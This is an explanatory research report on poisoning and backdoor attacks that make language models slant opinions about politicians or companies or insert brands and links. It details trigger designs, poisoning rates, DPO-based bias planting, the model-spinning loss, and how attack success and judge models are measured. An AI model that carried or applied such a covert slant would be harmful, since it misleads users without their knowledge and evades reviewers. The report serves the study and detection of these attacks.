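# Backdoors that steer a language model's opinions or insert brands and links into its answers

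## The parts of a steering attack

In a steering attack, an attacker tampers with a language model's training so that the model praises or criticizes a chosen subject, or inserts a chosen product or web address into its answers. The answers stay fluent and on topic, so a reader has little reason to suspect anything. Researchers describe these attacks using terms from older work on classifiers (programs that sort images or texts into categories), and the terms don't always fit.

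*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) introduces Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack that ties an opinion to a topic through poisoned instruction data. In the paper's example, a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" and gets a competent, readable analysis that is a bit more hostile than it should be. The same model answers questions about other politicians normally.

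Yan and colleagues published some answers from a small 2023 model they had steered this way. Asked about Biden's stance on gun violence prevention, the clean model (the same model trained without the poisoned examples) called him a strong supporter and listed his policies. The steered model listed similar policies but added that, according to many critics, these don't go far enough and Biden has done too little. GPT-4 graded the quality of the clean answer 8 out of 10 and the slanted one 7. Across 200 test questions about Biden, 44.5% of the steered model's answers were negative, compared with none of the clean model's. On questions about Kamala Harris, the figures were 1.5% and none.

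### Where training lets an attacker in

A chatbot goes through several rounds of training, often on data from different people.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer collects trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model has broad abilities but is hard to use in real applications. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit, and that nobody can check a corpus of this size by hand. An attacker can therefore easily add text to the pretraining data, but one person's text is a tiny part of the whole. The later stages use datasets small enough for a few bad examples to matter, but companies often check these datasets closely.

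Instruction tuning teaches the base model to answer requests. The developer collects pairs of an instruction and a good response, and trains the model to make each response more probable given its instruction. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) cites good results from only about 10,000 conversations, and notes that a modest number of corrupted examples can also change the model's behaviour. Alpaca, the model that Yan and colleagues attacked, had 52,000 training examples, so 520 poisoned ones made up 1% of the set.

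Training on preference ratings usually follows. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities before this training began. With either method, if an attacker gets slanted answers marked as better, the training pushes the chatbot towards the slant. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted opinions through DPO, using the slanted answer as the preferred one and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected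 one.

Distillation is a cheap way to give a small model, the student, some of the abilities of a large one, the teacher. The developer trains the student on answers collected from the teacher. Alpaca was trained this way, on responses from an OpenAI model. If the teacher is slanted, its slant can enter the student's training data without anyone tampering with that data directly. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that the slant could appear more often in the student than in the teacher.

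### Poison, trigger and payload

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide for people who build software on language models, lists both biases and backdoors as things that poisoning can introduce. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses a separate term, "model poisoning", for attacks in which someone with more access changes the model's parameters or the training process directly.

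A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a certain condition is met. The condition is the trigger, and what the model then does is the payload. Yan and colleagues write this down compactly. Let $X_t$ be the set of instructions that fit the trigger, and $p$ a hidden instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The attacker wants a model $M$ with

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

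The user never types $p$, and nobody else adds it to the input. The model has learned to answer as if it were there.

The second line of the formula needs training too. In the standard formulation, which Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, set out, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{poison}},$$

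where a loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones in the training data. The clean term keeps behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, and the poison term teaches the payload. An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset doesn't get to choose $\alpha$, but the poisoning rate does roughly the same job, because training averages the loss over all the examples.

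This report covers two payloads, stance steering and entity injection. Stance steering, which papers also call sentiment steering or spin, makes answers more favourable or more hostile to a subject. It doesn't require a false statement. As the gun violence answer shows, choosing what to mention and whose criticism to report is enough. Entity injection, which some papers call content injection, works a chosen name, product or web address into answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* used "McDonald's" as its test case. A program can find an injected name by searching for the string, but a person or a model has to read a slanted answer and judge it.

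Attacks use different kinds of trigger. One kind is the token trigger, a particular word or string in the input. Many attacks use a rare string such as "cf", which users would rarely type by accident but which stands out to a filter or a human reader. Das and colleagues also tried ordinary words, such as "honestly" and "lorry", and tested a design that requires several chosen words to all appear, in different parts of the prompt.

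A topic trigger, also called a semantic trigger, is the subject under discussion. Yan and colleagues define theirs by a description, "discussing Joe Biden", since nobody could list every question that fits. A politician's name falls between a string trigger and a topic trigger, because it is a string, but most people who ask about the politician will type it without any prompting from the attacker.

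Writing style can also be a trigger. Wei and colleagues rewrote texts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or a legal provision, keeping the meaning, and got models to add a line with a web address whenever the style appeared. Customers rarely write in biblical English, so in the scenario Wei and colleagues describe, the attacker has to supply the text, for example by filing a support ticket that a company's AI assistant will summarise. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) similarly uses emotional tone as a trigger, but ordinary users could plausibly write in an angry or anxious tone themselves.

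Some steering attacks have no trigger. The McDonald's attack aimed to get the brand into answers to any instruction. Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers. They call this a "non-backdoor" attack because it changes the model's behaviour for everyone.

### Is it really a backdoor?

Always-on steering is not strictly a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. Topic-triggered steering is harder to classify. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their attack is strictly "targeted poisoning" and that they use "backdoor" loosely.

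They take the distinction from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey mostly about image classifiers. The survey defines backdoor poisoning as an attack in which the attacker adds a specific pattern to some training inputs and gives them a chosen label. The model learns to connect the two, and later misclassifies any input that carries the pattern. In targeted poisoning, the attacker makes the model misclassify particular clean inputs without adding anything to them. A question about Biden's health plan is a clean input in this sense, since the trigger is the question's topic.

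But "targeted poisoning" doesn't fit very well either. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues reserves it for attacks that change the prediction on a small number of samples, and people can ask any number of questions about Biden. Its definition of "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal use so that users don't become suspicious. But an attacker who wants to sway opinion needs ordinary people to hit the trigger often, and they don't notice because the payload is mild.

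The distinction between a topic trigger and no trigger is also less clear than the labels suggest. A preference for HP over Epson shows only when someone asks about printers, much as hostility to Biden shows only when someone asks about Biden. Yan and colleagues count the subject as a trigger, but Zhang and colleagues don't. For anyone testing a model, how narrow the affected area is matters more than the label. A few dozen random questions might well expose a model that keeps bringing up McDonald's, but they would probably miss a bias about printers or Biden.

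### Why a slanted answer can also be a good one

A backdoored classifier gives wrong answers. If a trigger word makes it label a scathing film review as positive, anyone who reads the review can see the mistake. But a summary, analysis or recommendation can be written in many acceptable ways, and an attacker can choose among them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built an attack on this observation. They trained models against a sentiment classifier so that, for example, a summary of any article that mentioned a chosen name would come out positive. They call what they planted a meta-backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor the attacker decides in advance what the model should output for an input with the trigger. In a meta-backdoor the attacker only fixes a yes-or-no test on the output,

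$$t^*_{\text{meta}} : \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible outputs. The test returns 1 if an output produced in response to the trigger meets the attacker's aim, and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary backdoor fits the same form, but there the test is trivial: did the model output the wrong label that the attacker wanted? "Is this summary positive about the politician?" takes a second model to answer. And since any output that passes will do, the model remains free to fit its words to the article.

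A meta-backdoor therefore can't exist where only one answer is right. For example, when a model tags each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, there may be only one correct output. If a backdoored model gives the same correct output as a clean one, the attacker gains nothing, and if it gives any other output, it is wrong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that the main task has to be complex and its output rich, as with a passage of text.

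A similar limit appears in the later experiments. Yan and colleagues found that raising the poisoning rate above 1% did not make their model more hostile to Biden. They suggest this is probably because some test questions gave the model no opportunity to express hostility, such as those asking under whom Biden had served as vice president and what his key achievements were.

The quality of the slanted answers is less settled. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used standard scores that count overlapping words between a model's summary and a human one. These scores stayed largely the same, but they don't measure truthfulness, and the two researchers say that useful propaganda has to be plausible but need not be true. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade quality instead. On questions about Biden, the average fell from 7.3 out of 10 for the clean model to 5.3 for the steered one, while on general instructions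 it hardly changed. An unpoisoned model that they openly told to be negative lost about as much, from 7.8 to 5.7. So the loss seems to come from the slant itself, with little sign that the poisoning damaged the model. A judge comparing many answers can therefore detect a difference, but this is harder for a reader who sees only one. When Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

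### Who could plant it

The possible attackers differ mainly in how much they control. From least to most:

- A web commenter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider someone who posts comments on other people's web pages and hopes that a crawler collects them. They put the chance that a comment aimed at a given crawled page ends up in a pretraining corpus at about 0.13%. That sounds negligible, but automated posting can reach a very large number of pages.
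- An annotator. Developers pay outside firms or recruit volunteers to write example responses and rate answers, and some crowd-sourced projects let people sign up anonymously.
- A data supplier, who publishes a dataset, promotes it, and waits for developers to adopt it.
- The publisher of a modified model. This person takes an open model, fine-tunes it, and uploads the result to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where others download it with little idea of how it was trained.
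- The model's own maker. Das and colleagues have in mind a builder who wants to move public opinion for ideological reasons, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* mentions advertising.

An attacker in any of the first three positions has to get past the developer, and so does better with low poisoning rates and examples that look like honest data. A publisher or maker only has to fool users and anyone who inspects the finished model. Das and colleagues therefore tested poisoning rates of up to 100%, far above the 5% or less usual in earlier work.

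A line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message) could do the same job as training. Yan and colleagues say a maker might still choose training because users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, and a reviewer could also find the line in the logs.

### How it differs from prompt injection

Despite its name, Virtual Prompt Injection is not a form of prompt injection. In prompt injection, the attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this direct prompt injection when the attacker is the user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on someone else's behalf. Both forms work while the model is in use and require the attacker's text in the input each time.

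In a steering attack, the attacker needs to act only during training. After that, people with no bad intentions trigger the payload by asking ordinary questions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require a summariser with a positive spin to apply it to any article that mentions the name, including articles the attacker has never touched. The style triggers of Wei and colleagues are a mixed case, because the attacker also submits the support ticket that the model summarises. But the ticket contains only unusual phrasing, with no instruction, and a clean model would summarise it normally.

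The difference matters for defence because a filter that scans inputs for hidden instructions may catch a prompt injection, but "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" contains no hidden instructions.

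## How a shift in opinion or mentions is measured

One hostile answer about a politician proves little, because clean models sometimes criticise politicians too. Researchers therefore put a few hundred questions to a model and count the answers that show the payload. For a model $M$ and a set of prompts $P$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(M, P) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} s(M(x)),$$

where $s$ is 1 if an answer shows the payload and 0 if it doesn't. The hard parts are choosing the prompts and computing $s$.

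### What to compare the rate with

A high success rate can mean little on its own. *BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested, among other things, backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. One poisoned version of Mistral-7B complied 89.8% of the time with the trigger and 57.9% without it, a difference of about 32 points. But the original, unpoisoned model complied 83.2% of the time with the same trigger in the prompt, so the effect relative to that model is under 7 points.

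A study needs to measure how often the target opinion or mention appears in at least three sets of answers: the poisoned model's with the trigger, the poisoned model's without it, and the clean model's on the same prompts. With a token trigger, researchers can run every prompt twice, once with the string and once without. This doesn't work with a topic trigger, because removing Biden from a question about his health plan changes the question. The main comparison is then with the clean model's answers to the same questions. Yan and colleagues also trained a second clean model on the same extra questions about the topic as the poisoned one, but with ordinary answers. This control is stricter because extra questions about a topic might shift a model's tone even when the answers are ordinary.

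Contrast prompts are the same kinds of question about similar subjects, and they show how far the steering spreads. Yan and colleagues chose nine contrast subjects for each topic they attacked. Results on these subjects also need to be compared with a clean model's. The model steered against Biden was negative in 36.0% of its answers about Donald Trump, but the clean model's rate was 35.5%, so the figure is little evidence of spillover. The largest shift was in the model steered against OpenAI, whose negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. With about 200 answers per model, sampling error could easily account for three of those five points.

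Prompts on unrelated subjects are a weaker test of spillover than prompts about similar targets. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, tested models steered against Elon Musk on 60 prompts that name him and 100 that don't. For the strongest backdoor in each of six base models, the success rate was 55% to 100% on the Musk prompts and 0% to 3% on the others. But the judge counted only hostility towards Musk, and an answer about wind power will rarely mention him, so the rate on the other prompts was bound to be low. The test also wouldn't detect whether the backdoor had made answers about Jeff Bezos hostile. This kind of spillover occurred in another *ToxScreen* model, where a backdoor that switched off refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden also worked with Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

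A study should also report answer quality. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records how well each attacked model did its original task before and after poisoning. Hughes and colleagues used four standard multiple-choice benchmarks, and the poisoned model's average score stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's. These results show that the model still works in general, but they don't measure the quality of its answers about Musk.

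The GPT-4 grades that Yan and colleagues collected cover answers on the attacked topic. When the topic was Biden, steering the model towards praise lowered the grade by 0.7 points out of 10, about a third of the drop from steering it towards criticism. A slanted answer can also get a higher grade. Asked about the foreign policy challenges facing Biden's administration, the clean model listed them and got 7 out of 10. The model steered towards praise added several sentences on how committed and determined Biden was, and got 9. GPT-4 had been told to grade for depth and detail, and the flattering answer was much longer.

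### Counting names and scoring sentiment

For entity injection, $s$ comes from a string search. Yan and colleagues trained a model to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs, then searched for that line in its answers. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems, in 3.0% of answers to Java problems, and in none of the clean model's Python answers. String matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses misspellings and nicknames, and it counts a warning against a product as a mention of it. The clean model's rate matters more for a brand than for a web address, because ordinary answers about fast food often name McDonald's, while an unfamiliar address almost never appears by chance.

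Opinion is harder to measure than mentions. A sentiment classifier, a program trained on texts that people have labelled positive or negative, is fast and consistent, but many classifiers score the tone of the whole text. An accurate summary of an article about an earthquake may come out as negative even if it praises the minister who led the rescue. If an attacker has trained a model against one classifier, researchers should also test the model with another, since it may have learned to produce text that only the first classifier scores the way the attacker wanted.

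Most recent studies instead use a judge model to rate sentiment towards the subject. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score each answer from −5 to +5, and counted anything above zero as positive and anything below zero as negative. This ignores how strong the opinion is. On Biden and gun violence, the clean model's answer scored +4 and the favourably steered model's scored +5, so both count as positive and the success rate doesn't change. Reporting the average score as well would show the difference.

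Rates from different papers may not describe the same payload. In Li and colleagues' published examples of "sentiment steering", the model answers an ordinary request with the insult "You are stupid". They implement Yan and colleagues' topic trigger as the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt, even when the user only wants commas added to a sentence. Hughes and colleagues measure general sentiment steering by counting answers that are dramatically pessimistic about any subject. Neither rate measures how easily an attacker could make a model slightly unfair to a politician.

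### Scoring only answers that discuss the target

For their attack on Musk, Hughes and colleagues use a narrower score. The judge labels each answer's sentiment towards the target as negative, neutral or positive, or as "NA" if the answer doesn't discuss the target. The conditional attack success rate leaves out the NA answers:

$$\text{conditional ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{neg}}}{N_{\text{neg}} + N_{\text{neu}} + N_{\text{pos}}}.$$

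The main text of *ToxScreen* names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge for this attack, but the appendix names Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the appendix, Haiku produced the headline rates, including the 55% to 100% above, while Llama scored a search through about 24,000 possible trigger strings because Haiku would have cost too much. Llama also judged general sentiment steering.

To see what the condition changes, suppose an attacker targets a city's mayor, and two models each answer 100 questions about housing in that city.

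| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that discuss the mayor | 20 | 80 |
| Answers hostile to the mayor | 16 | 16 |
| Unconditional rate | 16% | 16% |
| Conditional rate | 80% | 20% |

Model A is hostile nearly every time the mayor comes up, while model B writes about the mayor much as a newspaper might, yet the unconditional rate makes them look equally biased. A judge that looked for any negativity would do even worse, because it would also count answers that are negative about rents rather than the mayor.

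The conditional rate can mislead too. If a model mentioned the mayor in only five of 100 answers and attacked him in all five, it would score 100%, though the other 95 answers would be harmless. Poisoning may also change how often a model brings up the target, and then the clean and poisoned rates come from different sets of questions. Reporting both the conditional rate and the share of answers that discuss the target addresses most of these problems.

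### When the clean model is already favourable

Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so an attack can add little when the clean model's rate is already high. Yan and colleagues steered models towards praise as well as criticism, and the clean model was already positive about two of their three topics. The last two columns of the table below are this report's own calculations. "Room left" is 100% minus the clean rate.

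| Topic | Clean model, positive answers | Steered model, positive answers | Gain in points | Gain as share of room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 82.5% | 93.0% | 10.5 | 60% |
| OpenAI | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 | 83% |
| Abortion | 35.5% | 73.0% | 37.5 | 58% |

Abortion looks by far the easiest topic to steer and Biden the hardest when the shift is measured in percentage points. As a share of the largest shift possible, abortion and Biden are about equal and OpenAI is the easiest, as it also was when Yan and colleagues steered the model towards criticism.

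Some answers can't reasonably be positive, so 100% positive is probably too high a ceiling. Yan and colleagues explicitly told the model that wrote the poisoned answers to be positive, and used its share of positive answers as the upper bound. That share was 98.0% on Biden, 97.5% on OpenAI and 83.5% on abortion. The attack closed 68%, 97% and 78% of the gap to those bounds.

These shares are less reliable when few answers are left to turn positive. For Biden, only 35 of 200 answers were not already positive, and the attack increased the number of positive answers by 21. The stricter control, which was also trained on extra questions about Biden with ordinary answers, was positive only 78.0% of the time. Using this control as the baseline raises the gain from 10.5 points to 15. A study of positive steering should therefore report the clean model's positive rate and the raw counts along with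 any percentage gain.

### How far to trust a judge model

A judge makes two kinds of error: it misses some hostile answers and wrongly flags some fair ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how these errors distort a reported rate. If $\theta$ is the true share of hostile answers, $q_1$ the chance that the judge flags a hostile answer, and $q_0$ the chance that it passes a fair one, then the expected measured share is

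$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose a judge catches 80% of hostile answers and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. A clean model with no hostile answers would score 10%, and a poisoned model with 40% would score 38%. The judge would report a shift of 28 points when the real one is 40. Researchers can undo this by having people label a sample of answers, estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ from it, and solving for $\theta$:

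$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Sampling adds uncertainty. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labelled answers.

If a judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on the clean and poisoned models' answers, its errors shrink the measured difference between the models but can't reverse it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and found that the judges were much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Using one model's correction for judge errors on both models could then give a confident result in the wrong direction. Something similar could happen with steering, because a mild, well-written slant is probably harder to label than open criticism. The sample for human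 labelling should therefore include answers from both the clean and the poisoned model.

The formula also helps interpret older results. ChatGPT labelled none of the clean model's 200 answers on Biden as negative, so it can't have been mislabelling many fair answers. The 44.5% it labelled negative for the steered model are then unlikely to be mostly false alarms, unless the judge behaved differently on those answers. The same argument doesn't work for positive steering. ChatGPT labelled 82.5% of the clean model's answers as positive, and that figure would be inflated if it tended to read neutral text about Biden as slightly favourable.

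Judge models have had mixed results when compared with human raters. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which studies attacks that plant text in the documents a model looks up, found that its judge matched the majority view of three researchers on 285 of 300 answers. On one of the three datasets, however, the judge wrongly counted 5 of 25 failed attacks as successes. Political lean is harder to judge. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between the average of three judge models and the average of three human raters, on 100 answers from the condition where the judges agreed least. Hughes and colleagues report no human check of their judges, and Yan and colleagues report none for ChatGPT's sentiment ratings.

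Agreement between judge models doesn't show that their scores are accurate, because the judges can share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different companies, chosen for their different political leanings. They agreed closely, but they gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5, where positive scores mean left-leaning. A clearly left-leaning answer got 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one got −62.3. A constant offset like this cancels out when researchers subtract the clean model's average score from the backdoored model's, but if they count every answer above zero as positive, some neutral answers will be included.

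A judge's bias may also depend on who the text is about. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. Although only the name changed, the models favoured left-wing and centrist politicians over right-wing ones, and larger models did so more strongly. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the bias but didn't remove it. These were models from 2024 or so, and a newer judge may do better. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts, and hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. The safest way to measure steering is to compare clean and poisoned answers about the same person, because a gap between the rates for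 Biden and Trump may come partly from the judge.

### What an answer leaves out

A judge that reads one answer at a time can easily miss an omission. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists "asymmetric coverage" (one-sided emphasis or missing viewpoints) as one of five forms of bias. To spot it, a judge has to know what a fair answer would include. OpenAI wrote reference answers for this purpose, but even those did not score zero for bias.

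Unequal treatment is easier to see when two answers are compared. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that makes the same request from two opposing political positions and checks whether the answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly, even if every sentence was polite and true. The same design would suit steering, by comparing answers to matched questions about a target and a rival, or answers from the clean and poisoned models. The scores would still depend on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

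Researchers can also ask readers directly. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors measured the slant that users perceive in models' answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This avoids the judge's own leanings, but readers can only report a slant they notice, so human labels may also undercount the mildest steering.

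## Training a model against a sentiment classifier

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built the first stance-steering backdoor in 2021 and called the technique model spinning. They described an early version that July, tested only on summaries, and the full version in December, and a security conference published the paper in 2022. The models they attacked, BART and GPT-2, date from 2019 and have fewer than half a billion parameters, so the results are now of historical interest. The method is still worth understanding because it lets an attacker plant an opinion without any training examples that express it.

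### No slanted examples to copy

Developers usually teach a model a behaviour by training it on examples. Teaching a summariser to flatter a certain politician this way would take thousands of articles that mention the politician, each paired with a plausible and flattering summary. No such collection existed, and if the politician was unknown, or the target was a new product instead, there might not even be articles to summarise. An attacker could write the summaries by hand, but that is a lot of work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ruled out generating them automatically, because that would require a model that could already write slanted summaries, which is what they were trying to build.

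They did have sentiment classifiers, which anyone could download. Because a classifier can recognise a flattering summary, they decided to train the summariser to produce text that the classifier would label positive.

Connecting the language model to the sentiment classifier was difficult. Training adjusts each of the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, so it has to calculate how the loss responds to small changes. At each position in a summary, the model outputs a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token per position to produce readable text, which the classifier scores. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "impressive" 0.3. After a tiny change in the weights, "large" is still the most probable token, so the program picks it again and the classifier's score stays the same. The calculation therefore can't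 show that "impressive" would have scored better.

Reinforcement learning is one way round this, but Hu, Yang and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017) that it tends to make training noisy. They had a harmless aim, to generate short sentences with a chosen sentiment and tense, and they skipped the picking step. Model spinning uses the same idea.

### Mixing word vectors

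A classifier starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token it reads. Instead of choosing one token and looking up its vector, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov averaged the vectors of all the tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the summariser gave them. If $p_i(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $i$, and $v_w$ is the classifier's vector for that token, the classifier receives

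$$e_i = \sum_w p_i(w)\, v_w.$$

They call this mixture a pseudo-word. In the example above, it would be 60% "large", 30% "impressive" and 10% everything else. The classifier reads a row of pseudo-words and estimates how likely the text is to be positive, and the loss $L$ is high when that estimate is low. A small change in the summariser's weights now changes the probabilities, the mixture and the score, so the error can flow back through the classifier into the summariser. By the chain rule,

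$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i(w)} = \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot v_w.$$

Training pushes the probability of each token in the vocabulary up or down, depending on how far the token's vector points in the direction that the classifier scores as more positive. "Impressive" becomes more probable even though the model would not have picked it. Because the model still chooses among words that suit the article, the slant can take a different form in each summary.

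The classifier's weights stay frozen during training. If they could change too, the loss might fall just because the classifier started labeling everything positive.

The two models also need matching vocabularies. BART and the classifiers, which were based on a model called RoBERTa, use the same vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. GPT-2 shares all but a few hundred of its tokens with RoBERTa, and a simple mapping covered the rest. A German-to-English translation model shared only 23,283 of its 58,101 tokens, and some content was lost before the text reached the classifier.

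A classifier used like this can also reward the wrong thing. Training software pads short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length. If the classifier had scored the filler too, the model could have earned a good score by putting positive words there without changing the summary, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov excluded those positions from the classifier's input. Pseudo-words carry a similar risk. Classifiers don't normally process blends of three words, and a good score for a blend doesn't guarantee a good score for the word the model finally outputs. Hu and colleagues addressed this by gradually sharpening the probabilities during training until each blend was close to a single word.

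### Making trigger examples by swapping names

The summariser also has to learn when to apply the slant, so it needs articles that contain the trigger. In most of the experiments, the trigger was the word "Bolshevik".

The simplest method is to replace a random word in each article with the trigger and leave the human-written reference summary unchanged. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a model trained this way learned the slant, but also learned never to mention the trigger in its summaries, because it had seen the word in many articles but never in a summary. An attacker gains little from a flattering summary that doesn't name the politician.

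The better method, "smart replace", finds a name that appears in both the article and its summary and changes every occurrence to the trigger. The model therefore trains on summaries that use the trigger where a name belongs. With smart replace, 65.3% of summaries of articles containing the trigger were positive, compared with 60.5% for random replacement. The altered summaries are ordinary BBC summaries apart from the changed name, so all of the slant comes from the classifier.

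The training set contains each original article and a copy with the trigger. An attacker who can only add a few examples to someone else's data can't build this set or attach a classifier to the training process. Model spinning therefore requires control of the training or of the code that runs it.

### The four terms of the loss

Let $x$ be an article and $y$ its reference summary, and let $x^*$ and $\tilde y$ be the same pair with the trigger swapped in. Let $z$ be the label the attacker wants from the classifier, such as "positive", and $\bar z$ the opposite label. The model minimises

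$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{spin}}(x^*, z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x^*, \tilde y) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{spin}}(x, \bar z)\Big].$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the model is from the reference summary, and $L_{\text{spin}}$ how far the classifier is from giving the chosen label.

- The first term teaches the model to summarise ordinary articles.
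- The second pushes summaries of trigger articles towards positive.
- The third compensates for the second. It keeps summaries of trigger articles close to the reference, so that they stay on topic.
- The fourth is meant to stop the slant from leaking into other articles. It pushes summaries without the trigger towards negative.

The weight $\alpha$ balances summarising against spinning, and an algorithm adjusted it during training. The constant $c$ scales down the two compensating terms. The main experiments with BART used $c = 4$, so these terms counted for a quarter of their full weight.

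Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied $c$ for the model with positive spin and measured quality with ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score. The clean model scored 41.7, and 41.2% of its summaries were positive.

| $c$ | ROUGE-1 with trigger | Positive with trigger | Positive without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 40.9 | 55.5% | 32.8% |
| 4 | 40.2 | 65.3% | 40.3% |
| 8 | 40.5 | 55.8% | 41.0% |
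| 16 | 39.9 | 58.6% | 40.9% |
| No compensating terms | 1.8 | 99.5% | 40.8% |

The last row shows why the third term is necessary. Without it, the model stopped summarising trigger articles and just produced text that satisfied the classifier. Nearly every output passed the classifier, but almost none of the words matched the reference.

The case for the fourth term is much weaker. Without either compensating term, the share of positive summaries for inputs lacking the trigger stayed within half a point of the clean model's. At full strength ($c = 1$), the compensating terms cut that share by almost half. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) explain in the July version of *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* that the fourth term makes the model more negative on ordinary articles. The term has no neutral target, and it continues to make the model more negative after the model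 has reached the clean model's level.

### What happened to the summaries

The main experiments used XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. About 204,000 articles were used for training and 11,000 for testing. BART had 140 million parameters, and the sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews. Each run was planned to take less than a day on one graphics card.

Besides sentiment classifiers, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried two other kinds. One detects toxic language, and they used its labels for general toxicity and for insults. The other judges entailment, or whether one text implies another. They trained the model so that its summaries would imply "success" in one experiment and "disaster" in another. The percentages below are the shares of summaries that got the attacker's label.

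| Attacker's label | Clean model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 40.2 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 41.2 |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 31.3% | 48.9% | 40.3 |
| Insult | 8.4% | 9.3% | 21.4% | 38.0 |
| Implies "success" | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| Implies "disaster" | 9.3% | 8.0% | 47.6% | 37.8 |

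The attack achieved all six aims to some degree, and the slant hardly appeared without the trigger. For positive spin, ROUGE-1 fell by 1.5 points, from 41.7 to 40.2, and the trigger word alone may explain part of that. In the July version, replacing one word of each article with the trigger lowered the clean model's score by 0.6 points but didn't change its share of positive summaries.

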